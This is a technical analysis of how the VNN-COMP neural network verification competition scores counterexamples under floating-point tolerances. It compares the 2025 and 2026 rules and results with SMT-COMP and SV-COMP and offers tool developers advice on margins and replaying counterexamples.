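| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 (2nd) | 1,360.1 (2nd) | −70.1 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 (3rd) | 1,218.5 (3rd) | −9.9 |
| CORA | 987.2 (4th) | 954.6 (4th) | −32.6 |
| NNV | 796.4 (5th) | 697.3 (6th) | −99.1 |
| nnenum | 740.3 (6th) | 740.8 (5th) | +0.5 |
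| SobolBox | 593.3 (7th) | 529.0 (7th) | −64.3 |

Only NNV and nnenum swap places. In the extended track, the results on all nine benchmarks are the same in both sets.

The number of answers judged incorrect changes far more than the ranking:

| Tool | Incorrect, zero → $10^{-6}$ | Credited safe answers, zero → $10^{-6}$ | Credited unsafe answers, both sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 → 437 | 1,122 → 740 | 317 |
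| NNV | 0 → 19 | 747 → 728 | 354 |
| CORA | 2 → 20 | 926 → 908 | 946 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 → 17 | 1,382 → 1,370 | 1,055 |
| PyRAT | 0 → 2 | 1,074 → 1,072 | 1,018 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 → 0 | 1,493 → 1,493 | 1,082 |
| nnenum | 0 → 0 | 810 → 810 | 786 |

The tolerance adds 382 + 19 + 18 + 12 + 2 = 433 incorrect answers. For every tool, the increase equals the fall in credited safe answers, so all 433 are safe answers that each earned 10 points without the tolerance and a 150-point penalty with it.

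No tool got credit for any additional violation under the more lenient check, although Kaulen and colleagues write that the tolerance may let the checker accept more counterexamples. The tolerance only hurt tools that had answered "safe".

### Four benchmarks

All the changes come from four of the sixteen regular benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Tool | Safe answers that became errors | Benchmark score |
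|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | SobolBox | 382 | 64.4 → 0 |
| CIFAR-100 | NNV | 19 | 100 → 0 |
| SoundnessBench | CORA | 18 | 36.0 → 0 |
| SoundnessBench | NeuralSAT | 12 | 84.0 → 0 |
| Metaroom | PyRAT | 2 | 100 → 68.7 |

The CIFAR-100 results alone were enough to cause the swap. At zero tolerance, NNV was credited with 190 safe answers on this benchmark and had the best score of any tool. With the tolerance, 19 of those answers became errors, leaving it with 1,710 − 2,850 = −1,140 points. Even nine errors would have put it behind nnenum, which didn't enter this benchmark.

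NNV's fall also raised the other tools' scores, because the highest total on the benchmark dropped from 1,900 points to 1,290. α,β-CROWN's points didn't change, but its score rose from 67.9 to 100. It then had the top score on all sixteen benchmarks, for a total of 1,600.

The 62 errors in the zero-tolerance results are also errors in the other set of results. SobolBox has 33 of them on SAT ReLU, 21 on safeNLP and one on ACAS Xu. CORA has two, one of them on a 12-instance benchmark about safety certificates for controllers. CORA solved the other 11 instances, but the error lowered its score on that benchmark from 91.7 to 0. It lost more points from this error than from its 18 additional errors on SoundnessBench.

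### Contradictory answers that both earned points

The unsafe counts did not change, which suggests that borderline counterexamples already earned points at zero tolerance but did not count as evidence against tools that had answered "safe". Readers can work out the rule's effect from the published tables and look up the exact rule in the scoring scripts, which the organisers put online.

CIFAR-100 has 200 instances. At zero tolerance, NNV got credit for 190 safe answers and α,β-CROWN for 29 unsafe ones. These add up to 219, so on at least 19 instances both tools earned 10 points, NNV for saying that no counterexample exists and α,β-CROWN for submitting one.

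The same calculation works for other benchmarks. On Metaroom, which has 100 instances, PyRAT got credit for 97 safe answers and α,β-CROWN for five unsafe ones, so at least two instances had both answers credited. On SoundnessBench, α,β-CROWN got credit for a violation on all 50 instances, yet CORA and NeuralSAT earned points for 18 and 12 safe answers. In each case, the overlap equals the number of errors that the tolerance adds.

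safeNLP takes one more step. α,β-CROWN answered all 1,080 instances, 433 as safe and 647 as unsafe, without an error in either set. If it had answered "safe" on any of the 382 instances where SobolBox got a new penalty, it would have got one too. It must therefore have called all 382 unsafe, and it earned points for them even at zero tolerance.

NeuralSAT and CORA may have erred on some of the same SoundnessBench instances, so between 421 and 433 distinct instances are affected. α,β-CROWN has a credited violation on all of them, so at least 39% of its 1,082 credited violations relied on counterexamples that did not count against a safe answer in the zero-tolerance set.

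The written rules instead put the burden of proof on the tool that claims a violation. Literal zero-tolerance scoring would have given α,β-CROWN at least 421 penalties. Its safeNLP score would have been 6,980 − 57,300 = −50,320 points, and its totals on CIFAR-100 and SoundnessBench would also have been negative.

The report therefore applied "zero tolerance" only when deciding whether a counterexample could refute another tool's answer. A borderline counterexample still earned points for the tool that found it. Ladner and colleagues later acknowledged that under the earlier tolerances two contradictory answers could in principle both count as correct, and the 2025 tables show that this happened hundreds of times.

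### Whether the safe answers were wrong

The tables cannot settle directly which of the two contradictory answers was right, but they contain some good evidence.

SoundnessBench is the clearest case, because every instance in its 2025 version had a counterexample. The 30 "safe" answers from CORA and NeuralSAT were therefore wrong, but they earned 300 points at zero tolerance. The scoring with tolerance gave the right result on this benchmark.

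On safeNLP, none of the other six tools got a new penalty, so only SobolBox had called any of the 382 instances safe, and its safe answers are not proofs. The violations are probably real. If the properties held and only the tolerance made them look violated, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT or PyRAT would probably have proved at least a few of them.

NNV was alone in the same way on CIFAR-100, where it answered "safe" on 190 of the 200 instances and never "unsafe". α,β-CROWN, the next best, proved only 100. NNV's developers say that for larger networks they also use conformal prediction, a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees. They don't say whether they used it here, but it would explain how NNV solved so many more instances than the strongest verifier and was wrong on some of them. If the 19 violations are real, one in ten of its "safe" answers was false.

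Metaroom is harder to judge because the published totals don't show whether the two safe answers PyRAT lost there were correct. Three other tools each got credit for five violations on the benchmark, while PyRAT found three. The benchmark's networks recognise objects in a room while the camera moves very slightly, for example by a hundredth of a millimetre. Such small movements may leave some pixels with a very narrow range, and an extra $10^{-6}$ at each end could then allow counterexamples that the original box excludes. PyRAT's two proofs could therefore be correct, in which case it lost 31.3 points only because of the tolerance. The proofs could also contain an error, although PyRAT's developers describe its bounds as sound even for floating-point arithmetic.

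### Changing with the tolerance and changing with the machine

Kaulen and colleagues introduced the tolerance because of differences between machines, but the two sets of results compare two thresholds, so the 433 errors are not a count of machine-dependent counterexamples. To find those, the organisers would have to replay each file on several machines and compare the verdicts. The report doesn't give the number of counterexamples whose verdict changed from one machine to another, or the benchmarks involved.

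The small network shows how the two things can come apart. Suppose machine A adds the −1 in the hidden unit last and machine B adds it first, both in float32. With $X_0 = 0.75$, three values of $X_1$ give these margins:

| $X_1$ | Margin on A | Margin on B | Zero tolerance | Tolerance of $10^{-6}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.75 - 2^{-24}$ | 0 | $-1.2 \times 10^{-7}$ | only A accepts | both accept |
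| $0.75 - 3 \cdot 2^{-24}$ | $-4.8 \times 10^{-7}$ | $-3.6 \times 10^{-7}$ | both reject | both accept |
| $0.75 - 9 \cdot 2^{-24}$ | $-9.5 \times 10^{-7}$ | $-1.07 \times 10^{-6}$ | both reject | only A accepts |

The first input is the kind that worried the organisers, and the tolerance solves the problem. The verdict on the second input changes with the tolerance but is the same on both machines. The verdict on the third depends on the machine only because of the tolerance.

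Rounding in the outputs is also unlikely to be the main cause, because safeNLP has so many borderline counterexamples. α,β-CROWN and PyRAT each got credit for 647 violations there, NeuralSAT for 645, CORA for 644 and nnenum for 636. These must be almost entirely the same instances, so all five tools submitted a counterexample on nearly all of the 382 instances in question. None of these counterexamples passed the exact check, since one that did would have refuted SobolBox. If output rounding were the main cause, five separate searches would have had to end within $10^{-6}$ of the decision boundary on hundreds of instances.

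A simpler explanation is that conversion to float32 can move an input value at the edge of the box just outside it. A safeNLP instance has 30 inputs. If ten of them are at a bound and each has an even chance of rounding outwards, the chance that all ten stay inside is 1 in 1,024. Every tool that searches in this way would have the same problem on the same instances, however large the violation in the outputs.

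A tolerance of $10^{-6}$ would allow this, since the shift is far smaller than that for values between −1 and 1. Kaulen and colleagues say they applied the tolerance when checking "the violation of the specification", and a VNN-LIB specification includes the input bounds. Ladner and colleagues likewise describe the older tolerances as relaxing the feasible region.

SoundnessBench also fits this explanation. In the original version, Zhou and colleagues planted counterexamples close to a corner of the box. Their target margin of 0.01 was ten thousand times the tolerance, so rounding in the outputs was unlikely to cancel it. But the competition used a newer set of networks, whose margins may be smaller.

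This is consistent with the organisers' finding that outputs differ between machines, which may explain some of the 433 changes. But most of them probably have a more ordinary cause, which would occur even if every computer added numbers in the same order. Finding out would require recording, for each submitted file, how far the input lies outside the box and how far the output misses the condition.

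### The rule for 2026

Kaulen and colleagues ended their report by calling for a discussion of the problem, and suggested research on counterexamples that hold on any hardware. Wooding (2026), in *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*, scheduled a rules meeting for 2 April, where that discussion could take place, and set a deadline of 1 May for the final rules. Wooding wrote that the procedures would be much the same as before and didn't mention counterexamples.

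The organisers presented the next results in Lisbon in July 2026. By then they had replaced the two sets of results with one rule that treats inputs and outputs differently. As Ladner and colleagues describe it, the checker first compares the input with the original bounds, without any tolerance. It then runs the network and gives one of these verdicts:

- CORRECT, if the outputs meet the violation condition exactly. The tool earns 10 points, and every safe answer on the instance is wrong.
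- CORRECT_WITH_TOLERANCE, if the outputs miss the condition by at most $10^{-4}$. The tool still earns 10 points, but safe answers keep theirs.
- INCORRECT otherwise, with the usual penalty.

Compared with the two 2025 scorings, this gives:

| Replayed counterexample | 2025, zero tolerance | 2025, $10^{-6}$ | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets every condition exactly | earns points and refutes safe answers | earns points and refutes safe answers | earns points and refutes safe answers |
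| Input inside the box, output short by up to $10^{-6}$ | earns points only | earns points and refutes safe answers | earns points only |
| Input inside the box, output short by $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-4}$ | not stated | not stated | earns points only |
| Input outside the box by up to $10^{-6}$ | apparently earns points only | apparently earns points and refutes safe answers | incorrect |

For outputs, the new rule makes explicit what was already implicit in the zero-tolerance scoring, so two contradictory answers can still both earn points. Ladner and colleagues criticise this outcome in earlier editions, but their rule prevents it only where the counterexample needed a larger input region. Where the counterexample's outputs fall short, they accept that both answers may earn points, to avoid penalising a tool for a rounding difference.

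The 2026 rules accept more false counterexamples than they need to in order to allow for rounding, because the output tolerance is a hundred times as large as in 2025. Suppose the small network's inputs have upper bounds of $X_0 = 0.75$ and $X_1 = 0.74996$. Their sum is at most 1.49996, so the margin is at most $-8 \times 10^{-5}$. That is more than 300 rounding steps below zero for this network, so no order of addition will turn it into a violation. The property holds, but a tool gets 10 points whether it proves this or submits the corner as a counterexample.

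At least the second tool's false counterexample can no longer make the first tool lose points for its correct proof. With a plain tolerance of $10^{-4}$, the first tool would have lost 150 points.

The new rule is much harsher on inputs than either 2025 scoring. If most of the borderline counterexamples in 2025 lay just outside the box, the same files would now count as incorrect, and the penalties would go to the tools that submitted them. If the shortfall was in the outputs instead, the new rule would reproduce the zero-tolerance ranking, with NNV ahead of nnenum. We cannot determine from the 2025 totals alone which outcome the rule would have produced.

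Ladner and colleagues also published the evaluation platform, so teams can run the competition's procedure on their own servers before submitting. This should catch a misformatted file or an input outside the box, though not every borderline output.

### What happened under the new rule

The 2026 regular track had thirteen tools and 24 benchmarks, so the highest possible score was 2,400:

| Tool | Score | Credited safe | Credited unsafe | Incorrect |
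|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| CORA | 1,055.5 | 878 | 898 | 1 |
| Bright | 1,000.5 | 1,026 | 1,022 | 0 |
| n2v | 984.5 | 632 | 1,045 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
| ACT | 650.3 | 799 | 759 | 10 |
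| nnenum | 489.3 | 683 | 695 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 204 | 355 | 2 |
| Agate | 0 | 254 | 0 | 955 |

Vibecheck, which placed second without an error, is a new tool that a team at Stony Brook University built in two months with the AI system Claude Code.

The results section contains only one ranking per track and omits the number of counterexamples that passed only with the tolerance, so readers can't use it to calculate the scores under either of the 2025 criteria. The error counts are some help, but they combine false "safe" answers with missing and invalid counterexamples.

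Agate's 955 errors are the easiest to explain. It was credited with no violations, which fits the late bug in its counterexample files. α,β-CROWN found 1,182 violations on the same track, so many of Agate's "unsafe" answers may have been true.

SobolBox made two errors in 2026, down from 55 or 437 in 2025, depending on the tolerance. It also gave far fewer safe answers, even though it entered safeNLP again: 204 were credited, compared with 1,122 at zero tolerance in 2025. The new rule could have prevented some false safe answers from being counted as errors because of borderline counterexamples, but giving fewer unproven answers reduces errors under any rule.

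Both reports list the same version of NeuralSAT's code, but the tool was credited with fewer violations in 2026 than in 2025, 998 instead of 1,055, and its errors rose from 5 or 17, depending on the tolerance, to 94. The number of violations fell even though the 2026 track included all sixteen benchmarks from 2025, two of them in revised form, and eight more. If the version number is correct and not left over from the 2025 report, the stricter input check is an obvious possible cause. nnenum similarly went from 786 violations and no errors to 695 violations and 58 errors, but its code had changed in the meantime. Ladner and colleagues don't explain either change.

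α,β-CROWN's single error is evidence on the other side. Its counterexamples were among those that failed the exact check on at least 421 instances in 2025, and in 2026 it faced safeNLP, CIFAR-100 and Metaroom again, now with no tolerance on inputs. If its inputs had still been just outside the box, it should have received hundreds of penalties. Its developers may have started to move inputs slightly inwards before writing them to the file. It is also possible that the new checker converts both the inputs and the bounds to float32 before comparing them, so that a value at the edge of the box passes.

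## Choosing a tolerance rule and producing counterexamples that pass it

The 2026 rule sets separate conditions for awarding points for a counterexample and for deducting 150 points from every tool that answered "safe". Organisers could set these conditions differently, and the choice matters when rounding can change the verdict.

### One counterexample under several rules

In the earlier example of the small network with the box that ends at $X_0 = 0.75$ and $X_1 = 0.75 - 2^{-24}$, the property holds for all real numbers. One tool, the prover, proves this and answers "safe". Another, the finder, answers "unsafe" and submits the corner of the box. As before, machine A adds the −1 in the hidden unit last and gets a tie, while machine B adds it first and gets the exact margin of $-1.2 \times 10^{-7}$.

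If a rejected counterexample costs 150 points, the two tools score as follows:

| Rule | Finder | Prover | Work per counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero tolerance, replay on A | +10 | −150 | one replay |
| Zero tolerance, replay on B | −150 | +10 | one replay |
| Absolute tolerance of $10^{-6}$ | +10 | −150 | one replay |
| Relative tolerance, $10^{-6}$ of the largest output | +10 | −150 | one replay |
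| Replay on the finder's own machine | as on A or B | as on A or B | one replay |
| Violation required on both A and B | −150 | +10 | two replays |
| Margin of at least $10^{-5}$ required | −150 | +10 | one replay |
| Exact evaluation | −150 | +10 | one slow run with fractions |
| Borderline instances unscored | 0 | 0 | one replay |
| 2026 rule, replay on A | +10 | −150 | one replay |
| 2026 rule, replay on B | +10 | +10 | one replay |

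The prover is right, but it loses 150 points under a tolerance of either kind. The 2026 rule prevents this penalty only on machine B, because the tie on machine A meets the condition exactly.

Checking with zero tolerance on one reference machine takes little compute and is repeatable, but it favours tools that round the same way as that machine. It can also reject a true violation. For example, suppose the violation condition is changed to $Y_0 \ge 0.3$ and a tool submits (0.9, 0.8), the input from the example file. In exact arithmetic $Y_0$ is 0.3, so the condition holds, and it still holds after both inputs are converted to float32. But machine A computes $Y_0$ as 0.29999995, so the counterexample is rejected.

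An absolute tolerance of $10^{-6}$ would accept the counterexample. This rule favours tools that stop at the boundary, including those that rely on Gurobi, whose default tolerance is also $10^{-6}$. But it also lets these tools overturn correct proofs.

### How much rounding a tolerance covers

A fixed tolerance covers fewer rounding steps for larger outputs:

| Output between | Steps within $10^{-6}$ | Steps within $10^{-4}$ |
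|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 8.4 | 839 |
| 8 and 16 | 1.05 | 105 |
| 16 and 32 | 0.52 | 52 |
| 64 and 128 | 0.13 | 13 |
| 1,024 and 2,048 | 0.008 | 0.82 |

The 2025 tolerance of $10^{-6}$ is about equal to the gap between adjacent float32 values near 10. When outputs are above 16, the difference between two of them is a multiple of $1.9 \times 10^{-6}$, so any nonzero shortfall is larger than the tolerance and the tolerance has no effect.

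Even near 1, eight steps may not be enough, because rounding errors build up inside the network. When a computer adds $n$ products $w_i x_i$ in float32, the error is, to a good approximation, at most

$$n \cdot 2^{-24} \cdot \sum_i |w_i x_i|.$$

Suppose a unit adds 512 products whose absolute values total 100, but the products mostly cancel and their sum is near 1. The bound is then 0.003. Actual errors are usually much smaller. If they were 100 to 1,000 times smaller, as Yao and colleagues measured for language models, they would lie between $3 \times 10^{-6}$ and $3 \times 10^{-5}$, still more than $10^{-6}$.

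So $10^{-6}$ is too small to allow for output rounding in many networks. The 2026 value of $10^{-4}$ would be large enough for this example, but it is far too large for networks like the small one.

The example shows that a relative tolerance, though it could adapt to each network, should not be scaled to the size of the output. The error depends on the terms in the sum, which can be large even when the output is small. Yao and colleagues work on a different problem, how a customer can check that a rented computer ran the agreed model. They avoid the scaling problem by setting a separate tolerance for each operation, using both theoretical limits and tighter limits from their GPU measurements.

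They also tested how much an attacker could hide within these limits. Up to 2.4% of the attacks on the language model Qwen3-8B succeeded under the theoretical limits, but none succeeded under the measured limits, even when those were made three times as wide. Tight limits matter in the competition too, even without an attacker, because an optimiser that looks for violations will also find points that pass only because of the checker's tolerance.

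The organisers could measure each network in a similar way. The 2026 regular track had 467 networks, so 100 sample inputs for each on three machine types would take about 140,000 short runs. This would help tools that find violations in networks with large outputs, where a fixed tolerance has no effect. A borderline counterexample could still overturn a correct proof.

### More machines or more precise arithmetic

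If the organisers replayed each counterexample on the tool's own machine, they would accept it whatever hardware the tool had used to find it, which favours tools that search on a GPU. However, the score of a tool that claimed a proof would then depend on which machine its rival had rented. The 2026 procedure partly adopts this approach: it uses the machine type that the team chose, but only its CPU. If the organisers also used the tool's own software, and the tool had misread the network, the replay would repeat the mistake and accept the counterexample.

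Requiring a violation on several machines favours provers and tools that find clear violations. This rule can reject a real violation if one machine rounds the wrong way, and accept a false one if all the machines make the same error. A replay is only one pass through the network, which weakens Yao and colleagues' objection that repeating whole computations takes a lot of compute for large models. In the 2026 regular track, the tools got credit for about 11,200 counterexamples. Replaying each one two more times would take about six hours at one second per replay, while the time limits allow a single tool up to 132 hours.

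Exact evaluation avoids rounding. Every float32 number is a fraction whose denominator is a power of two, so a computer can run a ReLU network on one input with exact fractions. The fractions get longer with every layer, which would make this very slow for a network like VGGNet16. Interval evaluation is faster. The computer calculates a lower and an upper bound for the margin and always rounds outwards. In 64-bit arithmetic, these bounds are easily precise enough to decide whether the finder's counterexample is valid. If the interval contains zero, the organisers need more digits or exact fractions. Functions such as the sigmoid rarely produce exact fractions, so they require intervals.

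Both methods favour provers, because most proofs are about the exact function. But they can wrongly reject failures that occur when the network runs. Exact evaluation would reject the SoftSign counterexample from Manino and colleagues, even though running the C code shows the decrease.

Whoever writes the property could decide which answer is wanted. VNN-LIB 2.0 lets them declare `real` or `float32`, so the checker could use exact evaluation for `real` and replay for `float32`. The 2026 rule does not make this distinction. Even a `float32` declaration does not fix the order of additions.

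### Requiring a margin or dropping the instance

Requiring a positive margin protects correct proofs with the least extra work. If a counterexample had to succeed by at least $10^{-5}$ to overturn a safe answer, the prover would keep its points on both machines. The organisers could add this requirement to the 2026 rule without more replays. Counterexamples with smaller margins would still earn 10 points, but other tools would no longer lose 150 points because of them.

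The drawback is that some false "safe" answers would go undetected. Every solution in the SAT ReLU benchmark has a margin of exactly zero, so no counterexample could overturn a false "safe" answer there. The organisers would have to use that benchmark's known answers or change its thresholds.

Leaving borderline instances unscored avoids a wrong verdict but denies credit to whichever tool was right. It also lets a tool submit a near miss to remove an instance it can't solve. In 2025 this rule would have dropped at least 421 instances, including 382 of the 1,080 in safeNLP. The rule works better as a last resort for the few cases that exact evaluation and several replays cannot settle.

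### What a tool should do before answering "unsafe"

A tool can avoid most of these disputes by checking its own counterexample in the form in which the organisers will receive it. A reasonable procedure is:

1. Convert the input to float32 and clip it to float32 numbers inside the original bounds.
2. Write the values with 17 significant digits and read the file back.
3. Replay the values from the file in onnxruntime, on a CPU and with one input at a time.
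4. If the margin is small or negative, continue the search.
5. Submit the file if it is likely to pass, and otherwise consider answering "unknown".

The clipping has to happen after the conversion, because rounding can push a value back outside the box. In Python, the following function finds the smallest and largest float32 numbers inside a pair of bounds:

```
def inward(lo, hi):
    l, h = np.float32(lo), np.float32(hi)
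    if float(l) < lo:
        l = np.nextafter(l, np.float32(np.inf))
    if float(h) > hi:
        h = np.nextafter(h, np.float32(-np.inf))
    return l, h
```

When the upper bound is 0.8, it returns 0.79999995 instead of the nearest float32 number, which is slightly above 0.8. This reduces the small network's margin by at most about $2 \times 10^{-7}$, whereas returning an input outside the box loses 150 points under the 2026 rule.

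Nine significant digits are enough to identify a float32 number, but they don't give its exact value. For example, the float32 number nearest to 0.8 is 0.8000000119…, which rounds to 0.800000012 at nine digits. If the checker first reads the file in 64 bits, it gets a slightly larger number than the tool used. With 17 digits, reading the file in 32 or 64 bits recovers the same value.

Replaying the file rather than the array in the tool's memory is important. A replay from the file could have revealed the late bug in Agate. Its developer has since fixed the bug and extended the tests to detect similar ones. A team can test the whole path on the evaluation platform that Ladner and colleagues published.

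None of the thirteen tool descriptions in the 2026 report mentions a final replay in onnxruntime or a minimum margin, although some tools may have both. Several describe methods that would make a larger margin easy to get:

- SobolBox pushes the network's outputs towards their extremes and then checks those points for violations. This tends to give larger margins than stopping at the first success.
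- NNV can compute the complete set of counterexamples for some networks, so it could choose one from the middle of the set.
- α,β-CROWN can calculate in 32 or 64 bits. The difference between two such runs on the same input gives a rough idea of the rounding error, and a margin ten times as large would be a sensible target.

Tools that use a linear solver can set it to maximise the margin instead of finding any feasible point. In the small network, with both inputs between 0 and 1, the solver would then return (1, 1), where the margin is 1, instead of a corner where the outputs tie.

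If the margin stays just below zero, the right decision depends on the rule. Under the 2026 rule, an input inside the box that falls short by $10^{-5}$ still earns 10 points, so the tool should submit it. Close to $-10^{-4}$, the chance of passing may drop below the break-even point of 93.75%, in which case "unknown" is the better answer. Before answering "unknown", the tool could try to prove the property, since a search that keeps ending just short of a violation may mean that there is none. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool from RWTH Aachen, attacks first, then tries a proof, and answers "unknown" if both fail.

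### Thresholds that keep instances away from the boundary

Benchmark proposers can prevent borderline cases before any tool runs. Let $m^*$ be the largest margin that any allowed input reaches. The correct answer to an instance does not depend on a tolerance $t$ if

$$m^* \ge t \qquad \text{or} \qquad m^* < -t.$$

The proposer can establish the first case with one counterexample whose margin is at least $t$. The second case requires a verifier to prove that no input comes within $t$ of a violation. If neither attempt succeeds, the proposer can change the threshold or accept that the instance may be borderline.

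Some current methods of choosing thresholds don't account for this. The power-grid benchmark ml4acopf adjusts the size of the input changes and the violation threshold according to whether a simple attack easily finds a counterexample. This can leave the threshold just beyond what the attack reaches, so that a stronger attack succeeds by a tiny margin. TLL Verify Bench instead uses sampled outputs to help choose a random threshold, so near ties should arise only by chance.

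The thresholds of SAT ReLU would be easy to improve. At present a counterexample needs $y_1 \ge 1$ and $y_2 \le 0$, which leaves no margin. In the construction shown earlier, the proposer could instead require

$$y_1 \ge 0.5 \qquad \text{and} \qquad y_2 \le 0.25.$$

A true solution has $y_1 = 1$ and $y_2 = 0$, so its margin would be 0.25. An unsatisfiable formula whose clauses each contain three different variables would still have no counterexample. If $y_2 \le 0.25$, the inputs differ from a set of zeros and ones by at most 0.25 in total. Those zeros and ones make at least one clause false, and that clause contributes at least 0.75 to the sum that the network subtracts from 1, so $y_1$ is at most 0.25, well below 0.5. The benchmark would then test tools' proofs without depending on a tolerance, though it would no longer test whether tools write zeros and ones exactly.

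If an output is a whole number, such as a count of pixels, a threshold halfway between two whole numbers has the same effect. With a clear gap, it also doesn't matter whether a condition uses < or ≤. That would have helped Agate, whose parser could not read strict inequalities when its developer submitted it.

The input bounds should also be numbers that float32 stores exactly, such as multiples of 1/1024 between 0 and 1. For other values, the proposer can round the bounds to float32 and print 17 digits. This matters most for inputs that the property fixes to a single value. If both bounds are 0.8, a checker that keeps them in 64 bits would reject every counterexample, because no float32 number equals 0.8.

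Roy and colleagues add that anyone who publishes a verification task should record the ONNX and VNN-LIB versions, which people sometimes omit. Without them, a later reader may replay the network under different definitions of its operations.

### How two older competitions check answers

SMT-COMP compares programs that decide whether logical formulas, often involving arithmetic, can be satisfied. Winterer, Jonáš and Kolárik (2026), in *21st International Satisfiability Modulo Theories Competition (SMT-COMP 2026)*, describe a separate track for checking solutions, called models. A solver that answers "sat" in this track must give a value for every unknown in the formula. A program called Dolmen then inserts the values and returns VALID, INVALID or UNKNOWN. The solver has 20 minutes to find the model, and the organisers expected to allow about 15 minutes to check it.

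The rules for this track set no numerical tolerance. A model for a formula about real numbers can contain exact fractions, and the formula has a fixed meaning, so the checker doesn't have to reproduce a particular machine's arithmetic. The track has divisions for whole numbers, real numbers and strings of bits, but none for floating-point arithmetic.

SMT-COMP penalizes formatting mistakes less than VNN-COMP does. A malformed or incomplete model counts as UNKNOWN and earns nothing, while an INVALID one counts as an error. (Another passage in the rules calls malformed models erroneous, but the scoring section follows Dolmen's verdict.) NeuralSAT lost all its points to a formatting mistake in VNN-COMP 2024. Under SMT-COMP's scoring rule, it would have lost only the points for the affected instances.

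For "unsat" answers, SMT-COMP still relies partly on agreement. In the main track, the organisers remove a formula with no known answer if two solvers contradict each other on it and neither made errors on the formulas with known answers. In another track, solvers must produce an unsatisfiable core, a contradictory subset of the formula's conditions. Other solvers then vote on whether the subset is contradictory, but only if they made no errors in the same division of the main track. The VNN-COMP organisers had no such filter when they compared answers in 2021.

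SV-COMP, the competition for programs that verify software, puts more weight on independent checking. Beyer and Strejček's *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)* explains that a tool usually has to submit a witness, a file with evidence for its answer. Separate programs called validators then try to confirm it. The 2026 competition evaluated 16 validators for C programs. A validator gets 1.5 minutes for a claimed violation and 5 minutes for a claimed proof, whereas the tool gets 15. The organisers cut the limit for proofs from 15 minutes to encourage witnesses that are much easier to check than the original problem.

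The correct answer to every SV-COMP verification task is known in advance, so the organisers can distinguish a false claim from a bad witness:

| Case | SV-COMP 2026 | VNN-COMP 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct proof | +2 if a validator confirms it or no witness is required | +10, without a check of the proof |
| Correct violation, confirmed | +1 | +10 |
| Correct violation, bad or missing evidence | 0 | −150 |
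| False violation | −16 | −150 |
| False proof | −32 | −150 if another tool refutes it |

The break-even confidence is about 94% for both answers in SV-COMP, almost the same as in VNN-COMP. The biggest difference, shown in the third row, is that SV-COMP gives no points for a correct claim with bad evidence, while VNN-COMP treats it as a wrong answer. VNN-COMP could do the same as SV-COMP for benchmarks with known answers, but on other benchmarks the organisers cannot tell a correct claim with bad evidence from a wrong claim.

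SV-COMP has not solved the problem of rounding either. In its category for programs with floating-point numbers, it doesn't support witnesses for proofs, so a tool gets the points for a correct "true" answer without evidence. In the separate contest between validators, the right verdict on a witness is often unknown. The organisers then score the witness only if at least two validators reached a verdict and at least 75% of them agree.

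### Proofs for safe answers

Kaulen and colleagues say a long-term goal for VNN-COMP is to require a checkable proof for every safe answer. They cite several papers on producing such proofs, including one by NeuralSAT's developers and one that Ladner and Wu co-authored.

The small network shows what a proof could contain. Let both inputs be at most 0.7. A violation requires $1 - h \le h$, or $h \ge 0.5$, and the ReLU gives two cases:

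- If $h = 0$, the condition becomes $0 \ge 0.5$, which is false.
- If $h = X_0 + X_1 - 1$, it becomes $X_0 + X_1 \ge 1.5$. Adding the two upper bounds gives $X_0 + X_1 \le 1.4$, a contradiction.

The checker must confirm that the cases cover every possibility and that the inequalities in each case contradict each other. It doesn't have to search for anything, but the file could be very long because a proof for a large network may have a huge number of cases.

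The proof checker still has to calculate, so rounding can affect its result. If the upper bounds are 0.75 and $0.75 - 2^{-24}$, a checker that adds them in float32 gets 1.5, so the contradiction disappears and the checker rejects a correct proof. In longer calculations, rounding can also make a wrong proof look right. Exact fractions avoid both errors, which is why one checker for Marabou's proofs, written in the theorem prover Imandra, uses exact arithmetic. Kaulen and colleagues do not specify which arithmetic the competition would require.

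A proof also needs a precise statement of what it proves. Roy and colleagues write that VNN-LIB 1.0's lack of a formal meaning hindered work on proof certificates. They have formalised version 2.0 in Agda, a language for machine-checked proofs, which gives developers a basis for proving that their tools interpret a property correctly. Defining the meaning of the ONNX file remains a separate problem.

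Even if the checker used exact arithmetic, there would still be a gap between the theoretical network and the one that runs. To close it, the proof would have to account for every rounding step of the actual program, which current tools do poorly. Manino and colleagues tested eight software verifiers on 912 small verification problems about neural network code. On average, the verifiers solved 11% of the problems correctly and gave wrong answers on 3%, and they could not reliably handle more than a single layer. The problems have been part of SV-COMP since 2026.

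Until such proofs are practical, an exact proof and a successful replay can both pass their checks and still contradict each other, as with the prover and the finder on machine A. But the organisers would then know that neither tool had made a mistake, and they could avoid penalising either.
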